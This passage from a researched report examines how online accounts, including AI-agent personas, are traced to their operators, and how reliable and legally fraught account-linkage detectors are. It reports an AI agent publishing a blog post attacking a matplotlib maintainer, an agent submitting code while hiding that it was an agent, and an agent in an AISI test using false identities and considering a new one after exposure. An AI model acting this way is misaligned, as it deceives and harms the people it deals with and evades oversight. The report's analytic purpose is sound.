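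Even an accurate ownership record didn't establish who had written a post. The database contained about 1.5 million access keys, and anyone who obtained an agent's key could post as that agent. *When Agents Talk* also found that people had bypassed the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns. Of the comments Li collected, 174,282 (39 percent) had no author name.

Li used the regularity of posting to try to determine which agents ran on their own and which had a person prompting them, since a person can interrupt an agent's schedule at any moment. He scored each agent with at least five posts by how much the gaps between its posts varied relative to their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a score of 1.5.

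| Score | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Running on a schedule | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a person | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These 9,838 agents were only 17.6 percent of those in the data, since the rest had posted fewer than five times. Li also looked for the first posts on six themes that had attracted wide attention, such as claims of consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans. None of these posts came from an agent clearly running on a schedule.

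The method may label many independent agents as human-influenced. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, its expected score is √(1 − *p*), or about 0.71 if it posts half the times it wakes. It would score below 0.5 only if it posted more than three quarters of the time. Li's middle group could therefore include many agents that nobody was prompting.

The site's shutdown could have had a larger effect. Moltbook went offline after the security breach for 44 hours, according to the study, though the shutdown and restart times it gives are about 68 hours apart. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours would score about 2.0. If the long gap were 44 hours, it would score 1.5. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. If he left it in, some of the most regular agents on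 the site would count as human-influenced.

The shutdown is also Li's main evidence that the method works. All owners had to reconnect their agents afterward, and he expected closely supervised agents to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But only agents active before the shutdown would have the long gap in their records, which might account for some of the difference. Elsewhere, Li gives the opposite explanation, attributing a rise in regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents returning before their owners did.

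*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It estimated that people steered about 15 to 20 percent of active posters to some degree and that most of the others were fully autonomous. It based this on posting patterns and statements in profiles, after removing automated spam. Neither study had a list of which posts people had prompted, so there is no way to tell which is more accurate.

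Timing was more useful for linking accounts to each other. The four accounts that often commented within seconds of one another produced 32.4 percent of the comments in the first part of Li's data, nearly all of them on February 5. Li attributed all four to one person but acknowledged that their varied text could also have come from several operators. Moltbook could have checked its ownership and connection records.

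Names are also weak evidence of a shared owner. Li found that 31 percent of the agents in his early data belonged to groups that shared a base name, as in "MoltBot_1" and "MoltBot_2". One group had 125 agents with the base name "Gpt", which many unrelated owners might have chosen.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent, which responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

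Shambaugh found from the agent's public activity that it had worked day and night for more than two days and had published the attack during that time. This suggested that no person was typing every message, though somebody could have asked for the post. The activity did not reveal who owned the agent.

The owner later contacted Shambaugh but stayed anonymous, describing the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The owner also shared the agent's personality file, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. These instructions are consistent with an attack that nobody specifically requested, but the account comes from the person with the most reason to deny responsibility.

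The owner had also switched the agent between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. A provider's logs might have contained the request that produced the post, but Shambaugh would have needed to know which provider to ask.

Other agents have contributed code without revealing that they are agents. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that an account called Kai Gritun opened more than 100 code submissions in two weeks, and that major projects accepted some of them. The account also emailed maintainers to offer paid services. An agent that sells services has to give customers a way to pay, and the payment details may be a better lead to its owner than its writing.

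### From an account to a responsible person

According to AI Investigations, an online resource for people who examine AI incidents, no established method or shared standard of evidence existed for this work as of June 2026. These cases suggest that an investigator first has to trace an account to a deployment, meaning a particular running agent with its instructions, tools and logs. The investigator then has to identify the company that developed the model and the person responsible for running the agent.

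| What the investigator needs to know | Evidence from public posts | Evidence from private records |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two accounts share an owner | Timing, mutual support, sometimes style | Sign-up and connection data, agent transcripts |
| Which deployment used an account | Usually nothing, unless the agent discloses it | Logs of the agent's actions |
| Which company's model it used | Style, mainly in long texts | The provider's request logs |
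| Who was responsible | Personal details the agent reveals, or an admission | Customer accounts, payment details, staff records |

Tracing the deployment is urgent because whoever runs the agent can turn it off. GitHub could suspend an account, but an agent could continue from another. During the AISI test, the agent considered adopting a new identity after Demir exposed it. The activity stopped when AISI ended the runs.

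Investigators can answer most of these questions more directly from private records than from public text, but in the AISI case two organizations each held part of the records. Chocron and colleagues' planted-text method could link an account to a provider's customer, but if an agent switches models, the method would work only with the provider whose model read the text. Some researchers have proposed agent identifiers, which could help if the owner used them honestly. On Moltbook, someone with a stolen key could have made a post that looked like the registered owner's.

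Developers and deployers may also share responsibility. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and AISI chose the task and ran it with internet access and filters disabled. Knowing who started a run, or that the agent invented the deception itself, doesn't settle how much blame each organization deserves.

Naming the operator of a campaign, such as a state-backed one run by a contractor, also requires evidence about purpose. In the AISI case, an outsider who traced the two GitHub accounts to their deployment would have correctly found that a British government body's agent was using false identities against a software developer. But it would have been wrong to call AISI the operator of a persona network, because nobody at AISI had decided to create these personas.

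## Error rates when linkage is applied to a whole platform

Demir had only one pair of GitHub accounts to compare. A platform searching for unknown persona networks has no initial suspects and may have to compare every account with every other, so even a tiny error rate can produce thousands of false links.

### Counting pairs

Suppose a forum has 100,000 accounts and a consulting firm runs 200 of them as personas. The accounts form about 5 billion pairs, of which 19,900, or about 1 in 250,000, are true links. If a linkage method finds half of the true links, or 9,950, its precision depends on how often it links two unrelated accounts.

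| Unrelated pairs wrongly linked | False links | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 million | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 50 million | 100 | 99% |

An error rate of 1 in 100 gave a precision of 42 percent in the earlier forum of 100 accounts, but it makes the results useless on a whole platform. Lowering the error rate helps more than finding more of the true links. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, even a method that found every true link would have a precision of only 28 percent.

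The platform could limit the comparison to accounts that have argued about the ballot measure. If 2,000 accounts had done so, including all 200 personas, there would be about 2 million pairs, and an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce only about 20 false links. But people who discuss the same subject resemble each other more than random users do, so the error rate would probably rise. If it rose to 1 in 100, there would be about 19,800 false links and precision would be 33 percent.

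Researchers often test detectors on data in which coordinated accounts are much more common than the 0.2 percent in this forum. In the 19 repost networks that Di Marco and colleagues built from takedown data, the share ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 51 percent and exceeded 10 percent in eight. A detector that caught 90 percent of coordinated accounts and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others would have a precision of 95 percent at a 51 percent share and about 3 percent in the forum.

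A detector's AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but its precision does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about defenses against deepfake fraud. In one example, 1 percent of interactions are attacks, and a defense stops 90 percent of the attacks while interrupting 1 percent of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6 percent. If only 0.1 percent of interactions were attacks, the same defense would have a precision of about 8 percent.

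### Why networks are easier to find than pairs

A platform can consider how many links an account has instead of acting on single links. Each of the 200 personas has 199 partners, so a method that finds half of the true links connects each persona to about 100 others. At an error rate of 1 in a million, an innocent account averages only 0.1 false links.

If errors are independent, the number of false links per account follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance that an innocent account has three or more false links is 1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²/2), or about 0.00015, which is about 15 of the 99,800 innocent accounts. The table shows how many innocent accounts the platform would flag at each threshold.

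| Links needed to flag an account | Innocent accounts flagged, at 1 error per million pairs | Innocent accounts flagged, at 1 error per 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 63,100 |
| 2 | 470 | 26,400 |
| 3 | 15 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 370 |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

With a threshold of three links and the lower error rate, the platform would flag all 200 personas and 15 innocent accounts, a precision of 93 percent, even though only 67 percent of the individual links are correct. At the higher error rate, a threshold of ten links would still flag the whole network with almost no false alarms.

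Setting a threshold on the number of links helps much less with small networks. If the firm ran only ten personas, each would have nine others to match and would be linked to four or five of them. At the lower error rate, a threshold of three links would catch about nine of the ten, along with the same 15 innocent accounts. At the higher rate, a threshold of five would catch five personas and 370 innocent accounts. An operator could therefore gain some protection by dividing a large network into small groups that have little in common.

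Missed links may also be concentrated in some of the personas. In a network of 200, a method could find half of the true links by linking 141 personas to one another and missing every link to the other 59, perhaps because those 59 ran on a different model. Lowering the threshold would not recover the missed links.

He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, report a similar gain from grouping in real fraud data from Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company. In one case of promotion abuse, a simple warning sign for individual accounts had a precision of only 16 percent. He and Loh then looked for merchants whose customers showed the sign far more often than usual, which raised precision to more than 91 percent and found over 99 percent of the known fraudsters.

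Their method works because fraudsters have to collect money through a limited number of merchants, which are expensive to replace. Personas are partly constrained in a similar way, since they must promote whatever the client is paying for. But a campaign's genuine supporters promote the same thing, whereas honest customers rarely gather in large numbers at a fraudulent merchant.

### When errors cluster

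The estimate of 15 innocent accounts assumes that false links fall at random across the forum. Suppose instead that 500 innocent accounts belong to fans of one band, who use the same slang, share the same videos and post just after each concert. If the method wrongly links 1 in 100 pairs of fans, each fan has about five false links, and about 437 of the 500 have at least three. The platform would then flag more than twice as many fans as personas, and precision would fall from 93 to 31 percent.

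An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the problem. The fans add only about 1,250 false links to the existing 5,000, so the forum's overall error rate rises from 1 to 1.25 per million pairs. A random sample of a million pairs would include about 25 pairs of fans, and the method would probably make no mistakes on them.

The platform could require tighter groups, such as three accounts all linked to each other. If errors were independent, the expected number of such groups among innocent accounts would be about 0.0002, but the fans alone would produce about 21.

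A threshold of 20 links would exclude nearly all the fans and still flag the 200 personas. It would miss a network of ten accounts, since each can have at most nine true links. It would also fail if the method wrongly linked one in five pairs of fans, because each fan would then have about 100 links, as many as a persona.

Real data contain groups like this. Iannucci and colleagues' statistical model treats pairs of accounts as independent, though they acknowledge that pairs sharing an account are correlated. In the clusters described earlier, made up mostly of control accounts, links were 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as links within the actual operations, depending on how the researchers modeled chance.

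A search for AI personas could wrongly group people who polish their posts with the same model, or unrelated operators who use it. A single unusual account can also be falsely matched to many others. For example, an account that reposts headlines from every news site may resemble hundreds of other accounts.

One safeguard is to establish that something was manipulated before looking at who took part. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, do this with product reviews:

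1. A program sees how many reviews of each star rating a product received in a given period, but not who wrote them.
2. It measures how far the ratings differ from the product's normal pattern and subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce on average. The result can be positive or negative.
3. Only after fixing this score does it look at the reviewers. Each account's total is the sum of the scores for the periods in which it posted, counted once per review.

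An account that left one review in each of three periods with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 would have a total of 0.6. Guo and colleagues tested the method by inserting manipulated reviews into historical Amazon data. It distinguished the manipulating accounts from identical accounts in an unmanipulated copy of the data with an AUC of 0.744. Using the number of reviews an account had written to tell them apart was no better than guessing.

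An auditor can check the first two steps without seeing any names, and the method uses separate evidence to find manipulation and to accuse people of it. But an honest customer who reviewed the same products in the same periods would also gain points, and fans rushing to praise a new album would distort its ratings. Guo and colleagues warn that a positive score doesn't establish coordination, intent or responsibility.

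### When only one account in 10,000 has a match

The error rates in the forum example are invented. Lermen and colleagues estimated real ones for their linkage method and used them to predict its performance when few accounts have a match. They calculate precision as follows:

Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

- π is the share of target accounts that have a match among the candidates.
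- TPR, the true positive rate, is recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of targets with a match for which the method names the wrong account.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets without a match for which the method names any account at all.

These rates count errors per target instead of per pair, because the method names at most one match for each target. Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit histories with no match among the 10,000 candidates to the 5,000 already in their time-split experiment. They used the results to make the estimate mentioned earlier, that recall is at least 9 percent at 90 percent precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match.

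That result requires an extremely low error rate. Of a million targets, 100 would have a match, and the method would find nine of them. To reach 90 percent precision, it could make only one wrong guess across the million.

The experiment was too small to measure such a rate. One wrong guess among 5,000 unmatched targets is a rate of 200 per million, which would limit precision to a third even if the method found all 100 matches. The method could therefore have achieved the reported result only if it made no wrong guesses on the unmatched targets at the chosen confidence threshold.

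A method that makes no errors in 5,000 attempts could still have a true error rate well above 1 in a million. A standard rule divides 3 by the number of attempts to get an upper limit with 95 percent confidence. Here the limit is 0.06 percent, or 600 wrong guesses per million targets. With that many wrong guesses and nine correct matches, precision would be about 1.5 percent.

Lermen and colleagues don't report this upper limit, which follows from their formula and sample size. FPIR depends only on the unmatched targets, as the derivation in their appendix confirms, so the 5,000 matched ones can't make the estimate more certain. They acknowledge that these estimates vary widely when matches are rare. The method may be as precise as they suggest, but they would need to test about 3 million unmatched targets without an error to support an FPIR of 1 in a million.

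The uncertainty matters less when matches are more common. In the forum, 200 of the 100,000 accounts have a match. With a recall of 9 percent, the method would correctly link 18 of them. If it wrongly linked 0.06 percent of the accounts without a match, which is the upper limit, it would also make about 60 wrong guesses, for a precision of 23 percent. If it wrongly linked 1 in a million, precision would be above 99 percent. Both precision figures ignore wrong guesses about the personas themselves. They also assume that the error rates stay the same with ten times as many candidates and with personas instead of people, which nobody has tested. To look for accounts with three or more links, the platform would also have to let the method name several matches per account.

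### Hamilton 68

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a US-based group, hosted a dashboard called Hamilton 68 from August 2017 to December 2018. It tracked posts from more than 600 Twitter accounts, which it presented as linked, "wittingly or unwittingly," to Russian influence activities. An algorithm chose influential accounts from networks that engaged with Russian media and propaganda, and the team did not check every account individually.

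News organizations used the dashboard as evidence of Russian activity. Reason (2023) cites the Politico headline "The Russian Bots Are Coming" and a Washington Post report on Russia-linked accounts supporting the Fox News host Laura Ingraham. In January 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about the list. According to the Daily Dot, a review found that only 36 of 644 accounts were registered in Russia. *Move Over, Jayson Blair*, Taibbi's account of the emails, quotes the Twitter executive Yoel Roth's concern about real people "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse."

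The Alliance responds that it never claimed all the accounts were Russian bots, and that journalists and politicians ignored its explanations. Its follow-up guidance described some accounts as bots, some as trolls and some as real users, many of them outside Russia. However, Racket News' *Hamilton 68* notes that the original page had a section headed "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls" and offered the dashboard to journalists as a way to identify Russian-sponsored campaigns.

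The dashboard's precision depends on the claim being tested. The figure of 36 out of 644 would suggest a precision of about 6 percent for the claim that people in Russia ran the accounts, although operators can hide their location when they sign up. Precision may have been much higher for the claim that the accounts helped spread Russian propaganda, since the algorithm selected for that. The word "unwittingly" also made the claim hard to disprove, because it could cover anyone who shared a piece of Russian propaganda without knowing it.

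Outsiders could not check either version because the Alliance never published the list. It says it wanted to protect the users from harassment, which is a reasonable concern since many were real people. It could still have given the list to an independent reviewer and published the results.

Academic claims can also weaken when researchers compare suspicious accounts with ordinary ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported that 13 states' operations had interacted intentionally and strategically, and presented case studies of Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, could not confirm claims of this kind once they added control accounts.

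### The claim that strikes on Yandex silenced Russian bots

Between October 7 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers owned by the Russian technology company Yandex. X users soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK. DiResta (2026) reports in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky helped spread the theory, and that much of the apparent support for it came from people who felt social media had become more pleasant.

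The main evidence was a real chart from the internet company Cloudflare, which showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that most of this traffic came from the crawler that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. The chart didn't count social media accounts. One widely shared version placed Reform UK's logo beside the chart, though the chart contained no data about the party.

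Graphika then checked the communities named in the posts. In communities related to the AfD, it counted 40,365 posts on Sunday, October 11, down 4 percent from 42,040 a week earlier. The number of accounts posting fell from 1,037 to 1,022. In the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday post total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent. None of the communities named in the claims had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

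*Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the monitoring company LetsData found no break in the networks' usual pattern. *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (Holnburger, 2026) reports that even Cloudflare could hardly measure social bots, because they imitate people and operate on platforms whose internal activity it can't see.

These checks don't rule out Russian-run accounts in the communities, since such accounts might use servers elsewhere. The loss of a few dozen accounts also wouldn't be visible in a total that often changes by 10 or 20 percent. But the people making the accusation had no evidence for it, and six of their most widely shared posts drew 6.3 million views.

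An outage could be useful evidence in a better-designed test. If 200 accounts stopped posting within minutes of a data center's failure and resumed when it recovered, they might well share infrastructure. Investigators would need to choose the suspected accounts before looking at their activity during the outage, and compare them with similar accounts to see how often that many go quiet together by chance.

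### Figures a detector should publish

A reader needs several figures to judge whether a detector's accusations are reliable. The table shows possible values for the forum, with an error rate of 1 in a million outside the fan group.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | One operator controls these accounts |
| Size of the search | 100,000 accounts, 5 billion pairs |
| Precision of single links over a range of base rates | 11% for a network of 50, 67% for 200, 89% for 400 |
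| Upper limit on the false-link rate | 1 per million pairs, if 3 million independent test pairs produced no errors |
| Error rate among similar people | 1 in 100 pairs of fans |
| Recall by network size, with a threshold of three links | 200 of 200 personas, but 9 of 10 in a small network |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends publishing the assumed base rate and the uncertainty along with precision. Test cases should also resemble the accounts the platform will search. About 2,450 unrelated accounts form 3 million pairs, but each account appears in thousands of them, so they provide less evidence than 3 million independent pairs would. Testers should report separate error rates for fan groups, unions and people who write with AI.

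The platform should also review a random sample of the links the detector flagged. If reviewers checked 300 of the forum's reported links and found 200 correct, the estimated precision would be 67 percent, give or take about five points. This works only if the reviewers can find out who controls the accounts, for example from connection records. If they rely on the same similarities as the detector, they may repeat its mistakes.

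The source of the labels can greatly change the measured precision. In a credit card fraud case at Grab, only 17 percent of the users that He and Loh's method flagged appeared in police records as fraudsters. People who examined the rest found that most seemed to be fraudsters too, and He and Loh estimated the true precision at 87 percent or higher. A platform should therefore report how many accounts it confirmed, how many it cleared and how many it couldn't decide.

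Platforms publish few of these error rates. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that the public should know the false-positive rates of passenger-screening systems. A platform could publish its error rates without naming any accounts or revealing the exact signals it uses. An independent auditor could then check the rates against the platform's private records.

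## Privacy, law and safeguards

Error rates measure how often a detector links unrelated accounts, but correct links can also do harm. Suppose that Ana, one of the forum's real voters, posts about gardening under her own name and criticizes immigration raids from a pseudonymous account. She never uses both in the same discussion. The more accurate the detector, the more reliably it would link her two accounts, and anyone who saw the link would learn the critic's name.

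To find the consulting firm's 200 personas among 100,000 accounts, the platform has to examine every account, and 499 of every 500 belong to people outside the network. The output is a list of accounts that share a controller or seem to work together. The platform would use it to remove personas, but a government looking for critics could use the same list to find the name behind an account or the other members of a protest group.

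### US demands for the identities of anonymous critics

Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times in February that the US Department of Homeland Security had sent hundreds of administrative subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord in the preceding months. The department issues these subpoenas without a judge's approval. It wanted the names, email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts that had criticized Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), one of its agencies, or had posted the locations of ICE agents. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of the subpoenas. Some companies told the users first and gave them 10 to 14 days to challenge the subpoenas in court.

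The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, lists known demands to technology companies from 2025 and 2026. The department withdrew its demands in 10 of the 15 entries, though a grand jury subpoena followed in two of those. Companies disclosed data in three entries. T-Mobile did so on the day it received a demand about the journalist Georgia Fort and others. The true share of demands that led to disclosure is probably higher, because a demand usually becomes public only when a user challenges it or a company reports it.

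Many of the demands relied on a 1930 tariff law that lets customs officials obtain records to calculate duties on imported goods. According to EFF, no court has upheld the use of this law to identify social media users, and the department has repeatedly withdrawn demands before a judge could rule. Two days after a court hearing in January 2026, it withdrew its demands concerning Montco Community Watch, a pair of Pennsylvania accounts that reported ICE sightings to about 10,000 followers.

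The government has since turned to grand jury subpoenas, which are secret and harder to challenge. In March 2026, it withdrew a customs summons for a Reddit user's identity after the user objected. A grand jury subpoena for the same information and more followed the next day, according to a statement by the user's lawyers at the Civil Liberties Defense Center, *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026). The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user* reports that the government told Reddit not to reveal the subpoena's existence. In June, a federal judge in Washington refused to quash it. An appeal in what appears to be the same case was pending in late October. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), EFF and other groups filed a brief against the subpoena at that time, according to Trujillo (2026), *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting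 Social Media Users*.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* (2026) reports that prosecutors sought the addresses and banking information of at least two anonymous users. On November 16, the ACLU filed a class action on behalf of four others. The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) describes an inquiry called "Investigation 18" and cites 35 related subpoenas, though the plaintiffs suspect there are many more. The government has until December 14 to respond, and the judge will hear arguments on January 6, according to The Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). The plaintiffs' claim that the investigation exists to punish dissent is so far only an allegation.

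The government's stated reason is safety. In the Montco case, its lawyer argued that the department could investigate threats to its officers and obstruction of their work. One plaintiff in the class action had reacted to an ICE-related shooting by writing that the agency should be burned to the ground, and a user on EFF's list had posted an officer's publicly available address information.

Many demands also have nothing to do with critics. Reddit received 21 administrative subpoenas from the department in the second half of 2025. EFF notes that the company objected to three, which covered 11 users who had criticized ICE, and considered most of the others routine. In *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government*, Whittaker (2026) reports that the company resisted four grand jury subpoenas about ICE-related posts in the first half of 2026, and that prosecutors withdrew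 them or stopped pursuing the data.

The case of David Streever, from Rochester, New York, shows what can happen to a critic whom the government can identify. After he sent ICE's leader an email likening him to a notorious Nazi, agents visited his home, and he received a written warning to stop. Agents visited him again when he was in New York City. Sundaram (2026) reports in *An ICE critic's email prompted a visit to the man's NY home* that a federal judge found in September 2026 that the government's threats had probably violated Streever's right to free speech.

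In these reports, the government asked companies for records, which gave the companies, and sometimes the users, a chance to object. None of the reports describes the government using a language model to link accounts. Linking accounts through public posts would require no subpoena, so a user might never learn of it. ICE already buys related tools. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records a $2 million purchase in September 2025 that included Tangles, which monitors social media accounts and tries to identify faces. 404 Media has reported on SocialNet, a tool from an ICE contractor that maps a person's activity and relationships.

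### The dispute over building linkage tools

People who want to limit linkage tools worry first that the tools make it easy to identify pseudonymous users. Skilled investigators could always identify some of these users, but the work took hours per person, so they reserved it for important targets. Lermen and colleagues warn that easy linkage removes this protection from activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers. The researchers withheld their code because it would make attacks on real accounts trivial.

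Tools and legal powers are also used beyond their original purpose, as the tariff law was. In 2015, the security company ZeroFox sent Baltimore police a list of "threat actors" that classified peaceful Black Lives Matter organizers as physical threats, according to The Intercept's *ICE Is Paying a Controversial AI Firm* (2026). In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security signed a $15 million contract with ZeroFox. ICE told its staff that the software would help keep their identities private. One ICE official feared that the agency would use it to find whistleblowers, though there is no evidence that it has.

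A detector also creates new records. If a platform stores a table of linked accounts, a subpoena for one account could be used to obtain every account linked to it. For example, if Ana posts about gardening from one account and posts criticism from another, an official who asks about the second could also obtain the first.

Others argue that hostile governments already have such tools. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarizes surveillance cases from Anthropic's September report. One Chinese religious affairs intelligence office replaced many teams of analysts by using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Chinese authorities also had Claude rate the political sensitivity of social media posts, then picked people to monitor more closely or question. Anthropic banned the accounts but has seen some such users move to openly available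 models. Withholding a research tool would not stop them, and it could leave platforms and independent investigators with weaker tools than the people they are trying to catch.

This is a good argument for publishing warnings, which is how Lermen and colleagues use it. They argue that any moderately skilled attacker could already copy their method, and that users can't protect themselves from a risk they haven't heard of. It is a weaker argument for releasing a tool, because a tool would also reach stalkers, employers and local police who could not have built one. The argument also depends on linkage helping defenders find AI-run personas, which nobody has tested directly.

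Governments and platforms also need different levels of accuracy. One reader of Schneier's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) suggested in a comment that the technology could tell bots from people. Another replied that a likely match couldn't prove guilt but might persuade a judge to issue a search warrant. A method that is wrong half the time would be useless for suspending accounts but would still give an investigator a short list of suspects, so poor accuracy protects critics less than it might seem.

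AI companies could try to stop people from using their models to identify critics. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that researchers at Citizen Lab, which studies digital surveillance, urged the companies to detect and refuse such requests, notify people and preserve evidence. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals would work, because their method consists of summarizing, searching and ranking, all of which look harmless. They also suggest that platforms limit bulk downloads of posts. That would slow attackers but also hinder outside researchers looking for persona networks.

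### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any living person who can reasonably be identified, including through a pseudonymous account. The invented nurse has no rights under it, but a platform can't know that she is invented until it has examined her account along with everyone else's. The extract stage of a linkage method fits the GDPR's definition of profiling almost exactly, since profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as interests, behavior or location.

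Profiling can be legal. A platform can argue that it needs profiling for its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but users' rights must not outweigh that interest. The rules are stricter for information about political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these stricter rules also cover information that reveals such facts indirectly. There is an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves. If Ana lived in the EU, this exception might cover her criticism of the raids but not the fact that she wrote it, which she kept hidden. The exceptions for research and for important public interests need a basis in EU or national law.

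The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. An automated decision to remove an account might qualify if someone depends on the account for work. Police forces follow a separate EU directive, so the GDPR's limits on platforms don't apply when they run their own linkage tools.

The EU's Digital Services Act pushes the largest platforms to look for fake networks. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks to society, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to study those risks:

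- **Non-public data.** Since October 29, 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets.
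- **Public data.** Researchers, including some at nonprofit groups, can ask the platform for access to posts that are already public.

Access to internal data could let outsiders check a platform's account links against its connection records, which they can rarely do now. But platforms don't always cooperate. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also doesn't cover smaller forums or, generally, the prompts that AI companies hold.

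Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Companies must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 50 applies from August 2, 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of AI systems already on the market more time to comply with the marking requirement.

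These duties also apply to openly available systems, but they would do little to expose the ten accounts arguing about the ballot measure, because a consulting firm that invents a nurse persona is unlikely to label her posts as AI-generated. The law could still help punish the firm once someone identifies it. The marking rule also exempts tools that only help with standard editing, so comments that honest users polish with AI would mostly stay unmarked. The same exemption might have covered some of the articles in the Bogus Bylines operation, which used ChatGPT for editing.

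### Anonymous speech in the United States

The US Constitution protects anonymous political speech from the government. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a local school tax and struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature. The Court left more room for laws that require campaigns to disclose their spending. A law requiring everyone who discusses a ballot measure online to give their name would therefore probably be struck down. It would be easier to defend a requirement that the consulting firm's client report what it paid for the campaign.

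Anonymous speakers usually have less protection from grand juries than from private lawsuits. In private lawsuits, many state courts follow a 2001 New Jersey decision, *Dendrite v. Doe*. The person suing must present evidence for the claim and try to notify the anonymous speaker, and the judge then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. In 2017, a federal appeals court enforced a grand jury subpoena for the identities of anonymous reviewers on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, because nothing suggested that the investigation was in bad faith. This helps explain why the ACLU calls Investigation 18 a "bad-faith" inquiry.

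The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from linking accounts or removing personas. Some states regulate bots directly. California, for example, has since 2019 banned using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. Like the European disclosure rules, that law allows penalties against operators but doesn't help investigators find them.

### Safeguards for a linkage tool

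A platform can limit the tool to linking accounts to each other. It would replace usernames with random codes, leave out sources such as LinkedIn, and show reviewers only the evidence that two accounts share a controller. These measures would prevent direct searches for real names, but they wouldn't protect Ana, because one of her accounts uses her real name. Anyone who could turn the codes back into usernames would identify her immediately.

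The tool would protect her better if it reported only groups of at least ten accounts, each linked to most of the others. It would then not report her pair of accounts, or those of a Wikipedia editor who uses a second account for safety. However, it would also miss small persona networks.

The larger danger is that real groups can also form dense clusters in a coordination graph. In September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security demanded the identities behind six Southern California accounts that documented immigration raids, including the Long Beach Rapid Response Network. Accounts like these cover the same events and may share the same alerts within minutes, so the graph could easily link them. Schroeder and colleagues describe a similar problem in Mali and Ethiopia, where the boundary between civic participation and coordinated influence is hard to draw. When a platform finds a dense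 cluster, it should therefore investigate and look for evidence of deception before it acts.

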